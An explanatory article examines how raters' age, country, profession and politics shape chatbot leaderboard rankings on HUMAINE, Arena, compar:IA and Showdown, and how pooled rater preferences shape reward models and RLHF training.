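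A high tie rate can make headline figures misleading. In December 2025, VentureBeat's *Gemini 3 Pro scores 69% trust in blinded testing up from 16%* reported that Google's newer model had greatly improved on its predecessor. The 69% is how often Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on the trust question across demographic groups, not the share of people who trusted it. A chatbot can rank first often even if most individual comparisons end in a tie.

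Older participants chose ties more often. For the overall winner, the tie rate rose from 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. For task performance, it rose from 32% to 39%, while for communication style it was between 17% and 20% in all age groups. The researchers suggest that younger people have clearer expectations of what a chatbot should be able to do.

HUMAINE's equations have one tie parameter per question, shared by all age groups. If older people are simply more inclined to call a tie, the equations can account for this only through smaller estimated gaps between the chatbots for that group. Some of the measured age difference could therefore reflect how readily people call ties. Smaller gaps would not change the chatbots' order, so Magistral's drop among older participants needs another explanation.

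### Different tastes or different questions

HUMAINE's equations have no term for conversation topic, so a negative adjustment for older raters could just as easily reflect the topics they discussed as their taste.

For some purposes the cause doesn't matter. If a company is building a general assistant for older customers, an age adjustment that includes topic mix is a reasonable guide to how satisfied they will be with answers to their own questions. The same adjustment would be a poor guide for a company building a tool for one subject, and weak evidence that older and younger people want different behaviour from an AI system.

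Petrova and colleagues had the data to investigate this. They used GPT-4.1 to classify the conversations afterwards and found that 71.5% were requests for information and 10.5% were requests for personal advice. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9%, followed by sport, technology, cooking and the creative arts. But they report these shares only for all participants together, and they don't use subject in the ranking. At the launch, Prolific listed the interaction between topics and demographics as future work. Comparing age groups within the same subjects would be a start, but people can still ask very different questions about the same subject, such as health.

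Response speed could also affect the ratings. Participants watched both replies appear, and some complained about slow ones. Scale AI adjusts its ratings for loading time, but HUMAINE's equations have no term for it. An age group that minds waiting more would therefore appear to dislike the slower chatbots rather than the delay.

The calculation also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up. A chatbot might be especially popular with young Republicans without being popular among young people or Republicans in general, and adding an adjustment for age to one for politics would miss this. Petrova and colleagues left out such combinations partly because the groups become small. The median group defined by all three characteristics has only 105 observations.

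The HUMAINE study checked the assumption by comparing the tie rates of combined groups with the sum of the separate effects. Combinations accounted for between 7% and 50% of the variation in tie rates, but the deviations in the American data were small, at most 2 percentage points. Chance could easily produce deviations of this size, since the smallest group in that analysis had 170 observations, which gives a standard error of 2.3 points at a tie rate of 10%. The largest British deviation was 8.5 points, but the smallest British group had 26 observations and a standard error of about 6 points. In any case, the check provides little evidence about the rankings, because it concerns how often people call a tie, and two groups with the same tie rate can still prefer opposite chatbots.

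### Age and country in the newer rankings

Prolific continues to add chatbots to the leaderboard. In December 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro led, Prolific's *Product Updates* still described age as the largest source of disagreement. By June 2026 the board covered 51 chatbots. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first to third for overall preference, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked fourth. The original winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was fifth, behind four chatbots that were all newer than the study.

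The June report focuses more on country than on age. The DeepSeek models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the US on average, while Claude Opus models and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in Britain. Prolific attributes this to Americans preferring substance and Britons preferring style. That describes which chatbots did well in each country, but the report includes no test of whether Americans and Britons asked about the same things.

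Prolific also reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the variation in how individuals judge, such as whether a person's answers on the separate qualities all favor the same chatbot. This figure does not cover which chatbot the person picks. When Prolific tried to predict the pick, it was right about 66% of the time, and information about the rater hardly helped.

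Demographic group can have a small effect on individual votes and still change the order of a leaderboard. Suppose one group chooses model A over model B 55% of the time, and another group of the same size does so 45% of the time. Knowing a person's group would explain just 1% of the variation in votes, yet the two groups would rank the models in opposite orders. Demographic rankings can therefore describe groups correctly but barely help predict what any one member will like.

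Bhatia (2026), in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*, reports that three new OpenAI models joined a leaderboard of 54 models in July. The best, GPT-5.6 Terra, ranked 27th despite the GPT-5.6 family's strong results on coding and security tests. Fewer than 3% of HUMAINE conversations involve technical assistance, and roughly four in ten answers about task performance are ties, so everyday users rarely see the skills those tests measure.

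The July results weakly suggest that age still matters. Terra ranked eight places below OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 overall, but early data suggested that three American groups preferred Terra, led by people aged 18 to 34. Bhatia warns that these first results have wide margins of error. Neither 2026 report gives an average rank change by age to compare with the original 2.8, so it is unclear whether the age gap has grown or narrowed among the newer chatbots.

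## Rankings from public voting platforms with different users

Petrova and colleagues selected their raters, whereas voting platforms accept votes from whoever uses them. Platforms can collect many more votes this way, but they usually collect little information about the voters. Three platforms with quite different users publish chatbot rankings: Arena, the French government's compar:IA, and Showdown, the leaderboard inside Scale AI's chat application.

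| | Arena | compar:IA | Showdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Visitors to a public website | Visitors to a public website, often in schools | Scale AI's registered contributors |
| What the operator knows about them | Very little | Very little | Age, region, education and job |
| Main language | English | French | English |
| Common subjects | Programming | Science, technology and education | Everyday questions and conversation |

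The platforms rank different sets of models, so comparing one list with another reveals little. The votes within each platform are more informative.

### How LMArena's ranking changes with the subject

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models, cast between April and July 2025 by visitors to LMArena (renamed Arena in late January 2026). Arena now publishes its own tables by subject, but the researchers used finer categories. A language model wrote a short description of each prompt, and the researchers grouped similar descriptions into 400 clusters and then into 53 broader categories, such as mathematics or cooking.

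About 30% of the prompts were about programming and software. Jung and colleagues take this as a sign that developers and AI specialists are overrepresented among the voters. They may well be, but many other people also ask for help with computers. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that software and data professionals wrote only 30% of the questions about technology on Showdown.

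For each category, Jung and colleagues ranked the models by the share of decided votes they won. They compared this order with the overall one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones:

| Category | Correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering; home maintenance; servers and storage | above 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
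| Web front ends (the visible part of a website) | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

Chance alone would keep these correlations below 1, because an average category has about 70 decided votes per model, which gives each win rate a standard error of 6 percentage points. The categories above 0.93 probably agree with the overall ranking about as closely as this much data could show, but a correlation of 0.60 is harder to explain by chance.

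In data processing, three of the eight Claude models reached the top five, although none was in the top 20 overall. Jung and colleagues asked a language model to explain these wins, and it attributed them to Claude's correctness and precision with structured data. This explanation is only a guess at the voters' reasons. The rankings are also somewhat uncertain because a plain win rate does not adjust for the strength of a model's opponents.

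The largest deviation was in mathematics, where minimax-m1, from the Chinese company MiniMax, rose from 19th place to first, winning 138 comparisons and losing 30. Its win rate in mathematics was more than eight standard errors above its win rate elsewhere. With about 2,800 combinations of model and category in the data, chance would produce some large gaps, but almost never one of that size.

Even in mathematics, voters considered more than whether the answer was correct. Jung and colleagues took questions with one correct answer and had two language models check the responses. The two checkers agreed with each other in 2,143 comparisons. Exactly one response was correct in 23% of these, and voters picked it 74% of the time. Both responses were correct in another 67%, yet voters still chose a winner more than half the time. The winning responses were often concise or clearly structured.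 When models were ranked by accuracy alone, minimax-m1 came fourth.

Voters' own opinions should matter most on political questions, where a response that takes a side will please some people and annoy others. Jung and colleagues found 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes, but only 6% of the responses took a side. In 81 decided contests between a one-sided response and a balanced one, the one-sided response won 54% of the time (margin of error 44% to 65%), which is compatible with a clear preference for either kind. Kimi K2, a Chinese model that took sides unusually often, ranked 16 places lower on these prompts than overall, but this sample was also small.

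Some votes carry little information about any subject. More than 1,000 prompts contained only a greeting, and voters chose a winner for 79% of these, a higher rate than across the whole dataset. They may have preferred the warmer reply or clicked at random. These prompts make up less than 1% of the total, so they can't have moved the ranking much.

Jung and colleagues built a tool that recalculates the ranking based on the categories a company chooses. This corrects the mix of topics but doesn't change who votes. If a hospital counted only medical prompts, the ranking would still reflect the preferences of whoever asks LMArena about medicine. Gu and colleagues found that only 11% of health questions on Showdown came from health professionals.

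### A French winner on compar:IA

The French Ministry of Culture and the state's digital department, DINUM, opened compar:IA in October 2024 to teach the public about chatbots and to collect French-language data for training them. Visitors need no account. They talk to two unnamed models and can react to individual messages or vote on the whole conversation. They then see the models' names and an estimate of the energy used.

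*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 300,000 visitors, 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026. About 89% of the prompts were in French. In June 2026, the compar:IA website displayed a lower vote total, 226,277. The public datasets held about 144,000 votes and 90,000 reactions at the end of May, according to compar:IA's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The two larger totals therefore probably include reactions to single messages.

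compar:IA collects no personal details, so nobody can reweight its votes to match the French population, as Petrova and colleagues did for the US and Britain. Termignon and colleagues believe its visitors are more interested in AI than most people. Many also come through schools and universities, which may explain why science, technology and education account for 32% of the prompts. Professional questions are probably rare because the platform publishes what people write. The mix of voters could change quickly. Pix, a national service that teaches and certifies digital skills, has added compar:IA to its AI course, and the team expects more than 1.5 million students to use it through the course in 2026, five times the number of visitors in the platform's first 16 months.

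In November 2025, the team published its first ranking, developed with PEReN, a government office that analyses digital platforms. Mistral Medium 3.1, from the French company Mistral, came first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed, ahead of the Chinese models Qwen 3 Max and DeepSeek V3.

*Popularity, Bias, and Sovereignty*, a post published on 17 November by the French AI school aivancity, criticises the result. It objects that voters reward fluent writing and a pleasant tone instead of accuracy, and that the French language favours Mistral. The post attributes some of its objections to unnamed "AI researchers" and does not test them. It also recommends the school's own ranking as the "most comprehensive and unbiased" in the French-speaking market.

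The critics and the platform's team hardly disagree on the main point. Termignon and colleagues describe the leaderboard as a record of relative preferences, "indicative rather than definitive", and say nobody should read it as a test of professional performance. It is still worth asking why these voters put Mistral first.

### Possible reasons for Mistral's lead

National pride is the easiest explanation to doubt, because voters see the models' names only after voting. Pride could affect the result only if voters recognised Mistral from its replies.

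Language is a more plausible explanation. aivancity argues that Mistral's models benefit from training on French text, and most people on compar:IA write in French. But Google's two models came next, and another Mistral model, Magistral Medium, finished in the top five in HUMAINE, whose participants lived in the US and Britain. Mistral's models can evidently do well without French prompts. Comparing the votes on French prompts with those on the 8.6% of prompts in English would be a useful check, since both come from the same platform. However, people might switch to English for particular tasks, such as programming, so the two sets of votes could differ in subject as well as language.

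Style is a somewhat better supported explanation. Mistral (2025) advertised Medium 3.1 for its improved tone as well as its performance. In HUMAINE, Magistral did better on conversational flow than on task performance. Termignon and colleagues list a confident or conversational manner and emojis among the features that may win votes regardless of content. All of this evidence is circumstantial, especially since Magistral and Medium 3.1 are different models.

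Termignon and colleagues also suspect that voters favour quick responses, which could have helped Google's fast Flash models. On Showdown, however, Scale AI found that slower responses did slightly better after it adjusted for length and formatting.

French visitors may also prefer different responses than other people do, whatever language they use. No comparison group judged the same responses, so the platform's votes cannot be used to test this.

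The choice of models also affected the list. The compar:IA team picks them for popularity, diversity and relevance to users, with particular attention to open models of different sizes. aivancity finds it suspicious that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B came only seventh, but that model, which anyone can download, was weaker than GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship at the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which finished outside the top ten, is a better example of a suspiciously low rank, though Anthropic had released it only at the end of September, leaving little time to collect votes.

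If the Bradley-Terry model fits the votes well, adding or removing one competitor does not change the order of the others. A missing competitor could therefore explain why Mistral ranked first instead of second, but not why it ranked above Google's Flash models or Claude.

The way compar:IA ran the models may also have put open models at a disadvantage. In the early months, proprietary models usually had a system prompt (hidden instructions for how a chatbot should behave), while open models had none. Some hosting companies may have run compressed versions of open models without disclosing it. These problems don't explain Mistral Medium 3.1's lead over Google's Gemini models, because all of them are proprietary.

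The method used to calculate rankings can also affect their accuracy. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes how researchers ranked models with several rating systems, using part of the votes from Chatbot Arena and another dataset, then checked the rankings against the remaining votes. Bradley-Terry was accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, was more accurate when the numbers were uneven. compar:IA uses Bradley-Terry and keeps adding models, so its newer entries are likely to have fewer votes and less reliable positions, but this is no reason to expect the errors to favour Mistral in particular.

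The calculation also combines votes on whole conversations with reactions to single messages, which gives more influence to people who react often. The team publishes both the votes and the reactions, so anyone can test whether Mistral would still lead without the reactions or under a different rating system. The other explanations are harder to check because the data include nothing about the voters.

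### Who votes on Showdown

Showdown has the voter information that compar:IA lacks. Its users are Scale AI's contributors, who get free access to many companies' models and can skip any comparison. Scale AI verifies them and allows each person one account. In 2025 their median age was 31. About a third lived in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe, and they wrote 65% of their prompts in English.

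Scale AI also says that 88.6% of its users have a college degree, but this figure includes the 32% of users it defines as "currently enrolled in a college or university program". Many of them presumably haven't graduated yet, so the share with a degree is probably below 88.6%. The users are still far more educated than the general public.

At least some of them probably also have experience judging AI responses as paid work, since Gu and colleagues sometimes call them "annotators". People with that experience might notice errors that a casual user would miss, or judge by standards they learned from a client's guidelines.

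Most comparisons come from people who vote only occasionally. People who have made fewer than 20 comparisons account for 95.3% of the total, and about 60% of participants have made three or fewer. Chen and colleagues found that Arena's votes depend much more on its most active voters.

However, Showdown users influence which models they judge, because every comparison includes the model they are currently using. Someone who likes Claude and uses it every day will often compare it with other models, while someone who never selects it will see it only as the alternative to their current model. Scale AI makes a general adjustment for the advantage of being the current model, but people who choose different models may differ in many other ways.

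### Do professions prefer different models?

Gu and colleagues sorted users into 12 professional groups by the job titles on their CVs. They first examined 583,043 prompts from ordinary conversations. Software engineers wanted a problem solved in 71% of their prompts, while legal professionals asked for help with writing more often than for information. The researchers then examined 108,176 comparisons between models, from May 2024 to November 2025, to see whether professions also preferred different models.

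To find out, they used a likelihood ratio test, which measures how much better a calculation fits the data when it has an extra source of information. The simpler calculation predicts each vote from the two models and from style, such as the length of the responses. The larger one also uses the voter's profession. Each assigns a probability, or likelihood (L), to the votes people actually cast. The test compares the two:

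LR = 2 × (ln L with profession − ln L without profession)

The larger calculation has 209 more adjustable numbers, or degrees of freedom. This would be consistent with letting the strengths of 20 models vary between 12 professions, with one model and one profession as reference points (19 × 11 = 209).

Extra parameters always improve the fit a little, even if they only capture chance. If profession made no difference, LR would average 209 and usually fall between about 170 and 250. Gu and colleagues obtained 392.62. When they also controlled for the topic of the prompt, LR fell to 304.65, which is still far above that range.

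With this many votes, even a slight difference can be statistically significant. Gu and colleagues don't report the size of the effect, but it is possible to estimate it. For closely matched models, the amount by which LR exceeds its chance average is roughly four times the number of votes times the square of the typical shift in win rate. Turned around, this gives

typical shift ≈ √((LR − 209) / (4 × 108,176))

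| | Topic ignored | Topic controlled |
|---|---|---|
| LR | 392.62 | 304.65 |
| Excess over the chance average | 184 | 96 |
| Typical shift in win rate | 2.1 percentage points | 1.5 percentage points |
| Equivalent in rating points | 14 | 10 |

After accounting for topic, knowing a voter's profession would change a prediction of 50% to about 51.5% or 48.5% on average, assuming the test used all 108,176 votes. Voters in some professions could differ much more about particular models.

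Shifts of this size could still matter in the middle of a leaderboard. In September 2025, the five models directly below the top two on Showdown were within about 15 points of each other, so a 10-point shift could change their order. GPT-5 Chat led the runner-up by 19 points and would more often have kept its place. The test shows only that the strength of people's preferences varies with profession, not that any two professions would rank the models differently.

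### Repeated votes and broad topics

The likelihood ratio test treats every vote as independent, but many users voted more than once. If one lawyer strongly prefers one model and votes ten times, the test counts those votes as ten separate pieces of evidence about lawyers. The problem is worse on Showdown because a user's current model appears in every comparison, so one person's votes often concern the same model.

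Statisticians approximate the effect by multiplying the chance average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of votes per person and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same person. If each person casts six votes and the correlation is only 0.05, the factor is 1.25. This raises the chance average from 209 to 261 and the usual 5% significance threshold from about 244 to 305. The result with topic controlled, 304.65, would then fall just short of significance. The result without that control would remain significant until the factor reached about 1.6.

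Most participants voted only a few times, so the true correction may be smaller than this, but Gu and colleagues do not mention making one. They could check by resampling whole users instead of single votes, or by counting only one vote per person.

The control for topic is also weak because it relied only on broad categories. In its technical report, Scale AI used just 13 topics, one of which covered all of computer science and technology. Even so, the control removed almost half of the excess in LR, which fell from 184 to 96. Finer topics might remove more of the effect.

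Two people whose prompts fall under the same broad topic may want quite different things from a model. Gu and colleagues found that health professionals wrote 24% of the questions about treating severe psychiatric disorders, but less than 3% of those about sleep and fatigue. Within technology, professionals wrote half of the questions about managing large groups of servers, compared with a fifth of those about image analysis.

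Users in different professions also ask questions of different difficulty. Scale AI's classifier rated 61% of health professionals' medical questions and 51% of lawyers' legal questions as highly difficult. Difficulty can change which model wins. When Scale AI compared Claude models with and without lengthy reasoning before answering, the reasoning helped on hard prompts but made little difference on easy ones. Doctors could therefore favour a reasoning model because they ask harder questions, even if other users shown the same responses would make the same choice.

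### Software engineers and Claude

Gu and colleagues looked more closely at 32,535 comparisons on coding tasks. They calculated one ranking from the votes of software engineers and another from everyone else's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each with and without extended reasoning, all scored markedly higher in the engineers' ranking.

Both rankings fix Llama 4 Maverick at 1,000 points, so if engineers disliked Llama more than other people did, every other model would score higher in the engineers' ranking. The finding therefore depends on the Claude models having gained more than their rivals, which is what Gu and colleagues describe. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025 and Haiku 4.5 in October, so users also had at most two months to compare them before the study's data ended.

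Jung and colleagues also found that Claude models rose in data processing. Claude may have an advantage on technical work that requires precision, which would explain both results if engineers bring more of that work to Showdown. Engineers may also be better at spotting faulty code, in which case they would prefer Claude's responses even on the same prompts as other users. Or they may just like how Claude writes and explains code.

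The Showdown votes are not enough to separate these explanations, because users decide what to ask, which model to talk to and whether to vote, and each decision may depend on their profession. Controlling for topic only partly accounts for what they ask. Arena and compar:IA have the same problem and also lack data on voters' professions.

### Private testing before release

What a developer does before releasing a model can also change its rank. LMArena allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously. Singh and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many versions and could choose which result to make public. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

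Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each score has a margin of error of ±10 points, as the leader's did in the earlier LMArena table. The best of two scores will be about 3 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 10 points too high. A gain of that size can change the order of closely matched models.

An advantage that comes purely from luck should fade if the site discards the private votes and rates the released model on new ones. But the versions may also differ in how they respond, for example in length or friendliness. The developer can then release the one that LMArena's visitors like best, and its higher score will last as long as their tastes stay the same. People on compar:IA or Showdown might have preferred a different version.

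Scale AI's rules for Showdown restrict this kind of selection. The public leaderboard lists only publicly available models and shows every score for at least 30 days, and the company gives 30 days' notice before removing a model. Scale AI also promises not to share the votes behind the ranking with outsiders, and to hold back similar data for 60 days. Developers therefore can't quietly withdraw a poor score from Showdown, though they can still test several versions on other raters before releasing one.

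## The same responses judged by different people and by different reward models

On voting platforms, people write their own prompts, so two groups may rank the models differently only because they asked for different things. Researchers can rule this out by showing everyone the same prompts with the same responses.

Suppose that two groups judge the same list of prompts. Write w(t) for the share of prompts on topic t, and p₁(t) and p₂(t) for the rates at which the two groups prefer model A on that topic. The difference between their overall win rates for A is then

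difference = sum over topics of w(t) × [p₁(t) − p₂(t)]

When different judges rate the same responses, any difference in their ratings comes from the judges. Keeping the responses the same also removes the effects of a model wording its answer differently each time, replying slowly or being led into a different conversation.

The topic shares still matter, but now the researchers choose them. If two groups agree about recipes but are 30 percentage points apart on politics, a list with 10% political prompts produces an overall difference of 3 points, and a list with 50% produces 15. Participants also judge answers to questions they didn't ask, and may care about different things than they would if the questions were their own. Judges can disagree even when they share the same values, because some people know more about the subject or read more carefully.

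*DICES Dataset* (2023), an early dataset of this kind, contains safety ratings of conversations between people and a chatbot, from a large and varied group of raters. *SimBench* (2025), which reuses some of the ratings, describes a set of 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke the chatbot. The 173 raters, balanced by gender and between the United States and India, judged whether the chatbot's last reply was unsafe. Each question received about 72 ratings. If half came from each country, the gap between the countries on a single question has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so only a large gap could be distinguished from chance. Averaging over many conversations reduces the error, but the comparison still depends on fewer than 90 people per country.

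Researchers cannot rank chatbots from these ratings, because each conversation ends in a single reply, with no other reply to compare it with. If raters in one country call more replies unsafe, they may just be stricter. To find differences that could change a ranking, researchers need people to choose between responses.

### Sixty everyday prompts in five countries

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues, many of whom worked at Meta, had 15,000 people judge the same responses. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples that matched each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender, education and region.

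The researchers wrote 60 prompts for everyday uses of a chatbot, such as "Who were the Normans?" or "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" Each participant saw 20 of them and picked a favourite from four short responses to each. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote all four responses. One was its default answer. For the other three, the researchers told the model to vary the values behind its answers, then selected one response from each end of a scale and a balanced one from the middle.

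For 70% of the prompts, the scale was one of two that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey:

- traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) against secular-rational ones (reason, openness to social change)
- survival values (economic and physical security) against self-expression (individual autonomy, tolerance, a say in decisions)

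Participants scored 1 for choosing the secular-rational or self-expression response, 0.5 for the balanced response and 0 for the traditional or survival response. Each participant's position on a scale was the average of these scores.

Participants' positions had much the same distribution in all five countries. They clustered around the middle of both scales, but many people fell clearly on one side or the other. This similarity is surprising because Inglehart and Welzel's scales separate countries well in the original survey. However, that survey asks about topics such as God, abortion and national pride, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that requests for travel tips or writing help don't bring out the same differences.

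The evidence about countries is stronger than the evidence about individuals. About 14 of a participant's 20 prompts concerned the two scales, or seven per scale if they were equally common. The main analysis left out every choice of the default answer, which Americans chose 61% of the time, so a typical American's position on each scale depends on about three choices. If people picked three times at random among the curated responses, their averages would have a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, and would also cluster around the middle and spread out to both sides.

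Averaging over thousands of people removes this noise from the comparison between countries. But similar averages don't show that people in those countries share the same values, because the countries would also look alike on these scales if many participants chose the clearest or friendliest response and ignored its values. A better test of individual differences would compute each person's position from half of their prompts and check whether it predicts their choices on the rest.

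### When similar responses hide disagreement

Zhang and colleagues also gave the prompts to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer leaned further towards one end of a scale than the balanced response did. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' labels for the curated responses 80% to 91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. In French, Italian and Portuguese they leaned the same way, though less consistently, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

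The researchers call this lack of variety an "algorithmic monoculture" and calculate that the models' English answers match only 41% of participants' positions. That figure is probably too low, because each model's position is an average of its answers to all the prompts, while each person's is based on only a few choices. People would therefore look more spread out than models even if their preferences varied no more. This difference less easily explains why the models lean to one side.

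The lean affects what we can learn from preference votes. Suppose somebody writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and some people want comfort drawn from their faith while others want a secular reply. If both candidate responses are secular, both groups have to choose on other grounds, such as warmth or length, and their votes may agree perfectly even though they want different things.

The Bradley-Terry model makes this easy to see. Let x be a response's position on a scale of values and k a group's taste for that end of the scale. If two responses are otherwise equally good, their difference in strength for that group is

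k × (x_A − x_B)

Let k be +1 for one group and −1 for the other. If A's position is 0.9 and B's is 0.1, the first group prefers A 69% of the time and the second 31%. If B's position is 0.8 instead, the rates are 52.5% and 47.5%, and detecting the disagreement would take a large sample. When the two positions are equal, taste has no effect on the rates, no matter how strongly the groups differ.

Taking responses from many models doesn't solve the problem if all the models favor the same values. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a set of four responses to the survey prompts contained at least one that expressed a given value. When a model wrote the four separately, the average was 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values. When it wrote all four at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," the averages rose to 60% and 53%. They call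 the second method negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely.

To find out how much the choice of responses matters for training, the researchers took prompts from PRISM and three sets of responses to them: PRISM's originals from 21 models, new ones that Llama wrote separately, and new ones that Llama wrote together to be diverse. GPT-4o chose between responses by one consistent criterion, such as which was more traditional, and the researchers fine-tuned models on its choices. With the first two sets, the fine-tuned models met the criterion better than the same models without fine-tuning only slightly more often than chance. With the diverse set, they did better around 70% to 90% of the time. Because GPT-4o applied the same criterion to all three sets, the failures came from the responses it had to choose between.

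Groups may agree on a leaderboard only because the models are alike. Their agreement still applies to someone choosing among existing models, but it is much weaker evidence of what people would choose if developers offered a wider range.

Zhang and colleagues used the same method to build Community Alignment, a separate dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Each conversation began with four responses, three written to differ and one default answer. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset records disagreements about the same text. Ten judgements are weak evidence about a single prompt, because even if people were evenly divided between two responses, a split of 7–3 or wider would occur about a third of the time. Pooling prompts of the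 same kind would give more reliable estimates, as would using the many judgements from each person, a median of 67 compared with 19 in PRISM. Like the survey, the dataset compares responses written for the purpose, so it does not rank chatbots.

### Democrats and Republicans reading the same political answers

Political answers offer a more direct test because the judges belong to groups with known disagreements and the responses come from competing models. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes an American study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and the death penalty, to 24 models from eight companies. Participants then judged which way the answers leaned. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view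 LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 18 judgements each, 180,126 in total, comparing answers in pairs without knowing which models had written them.

Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. On 18 of the 30 questions, participants from both parties judged nearly all the models' answers left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant overall, four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Participants from both parties rated the models of xAI, Elon Musk's company, as having the second-strongest slant.

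Republicans perceived more slant than Democrats did. If Republicans placed every model further left by the same amount, both parties would still rank the models in the same order. The parties' agreement about xAI is consistent with this, but it covers only one position out of eight, so it does not show that they agreed on the whole order.

Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* gives results from a second round, covering major models released by late summer 2025. This time xAI's Grok had the strongest left-leaning slant, and Google's Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable slant. Republicans again perceived more slant than Democrats, who still saw it in three of the five models. A uniform difference between the two parties' ratings could produce this result too, if it put Democrats' ratings of the two least slanted models close enough to neutral.

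Gemini also stood out in a later Washington Post test of six newer models. The Decoder reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both political perspectives in 93% of cases, while OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models leaned furthest left. DeepSeek had placed very differently in the first study, but the later test used different models and a different method.

Two people can agree that an answer leans left but differ on whether they like it. Hall reports some disagreement of this kind, with Republicans and Democrats each rating answers that leaned toward their own party higher than the other group did. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers judged unslanted.

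How much agreement this represents depends on who decided that an answer was unslanted. If participants judged this themselves, they may have called the answers they agreed with unslanted. Democrats and Republicans could then both prefer "unslanted" answers while meaning different ones. Having a separate group of people classify the answers would remove this problem.

Changing the answers themselves provides better evidence. When the researchers instructed models to stay neutral, participants found the answers less biased and of higher quality, and said they were more likely to use the models. The Polarization Research Lab reports that perceived left-leaning slant fell most among Republicans. A developer who gave its chatbot this instruction might gain more from Republican raters than from Democratic ones, which would be a real group-by-model interaction. Hall acknowledges that participants'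 reactions do not settle whether the neutral answers are more accurate.

### How a group's preferences become part of a reward model

Researchers can recalculate a leaderboard's ranking for a different population of raters if the individual votes have been kept. They cannot do this with a reward model, because training combines the raters' preferences into one scoring rule.

Suppose that a prompt has two possible responses, X and Y. One group of raters prefers X 80% of the time and another group prefers it 30% of the time. The developer collects comparisons from both but records only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. If X wins a share p of all the comparisons, the gap between its score and Y's that best fits these choices is

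score(X) − score(Y) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The share p depends on how many comparisons each group supplied:

| First group's share of comparisons | X's pooled win rate | Score of X minus score of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 50% | 55% | +0.20 |
| 70% | 65% | +0.62 |

Changing the mix of raters can reverse the ranking of responses, just as it can on a leaderboard. The meaning of the pooled scores becomes more complicated with many prompts and many kinds of response, as a theorem about hidden differences between raters shows.

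The scores do not show which raters preferred which responses. A developer who later decides that the second group should have counted for more cannot increase its weight in the finished reward model. The developer has to retrain the model, which requires data that still identifies the raters. Anyone who trains a reward model on the dataset in which 28 Americans supplied most of the judgements also builds those people's weight in the data into the model.

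Training a chatbot with the reward model can then turn a modest majority into near unanimity. In the standard version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best possible result multiplies the odds of writing X instead of Y by

exp([score(X) − score(Y)] / β)

With the gap of 0.62 from the last row and a β of 0.1, the odds of writing X rather than Y grow by a factor of nearly 500. A chatbot that wrote the two responses equally often before training would now write X about 99.8% of the time, although 35% of the judgements favoured Y. Actual training stops short of this ideal solution but pushes in the same direction.

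### What else shapes a reward model's scores

The responses that raters compare matter as well as the raters themselves, and Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows why. If nobody had to choose between a religious reply and a secular one, the training data contain nothing about that preference, but the reward model will still score both.

Where the comparisons give no guidance, the score depends heavily on the language model the developer starts from (the base model). That model has already learned associations between words from its training text. Two developers could hire the same raters and still get different scores if one started from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama.

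A reward model's scores also depend on its training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve. The Bradley-Terry objective uses only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Scores for different prompts therefore have no common zero, and two reward models can give very different numbers while ranking the responses identically. If a developer trains the model to predict marks out of ten, the raters' strictness becomes part of the scores.

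These influences make it hard to infer a rater group's opinions from a reward model. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared reward models with demographic groups on controversial topics and found that the models matched several groups' opinions poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Adding prompts to steer the scores towards a particular group's preferences was not enough to correct these problems.

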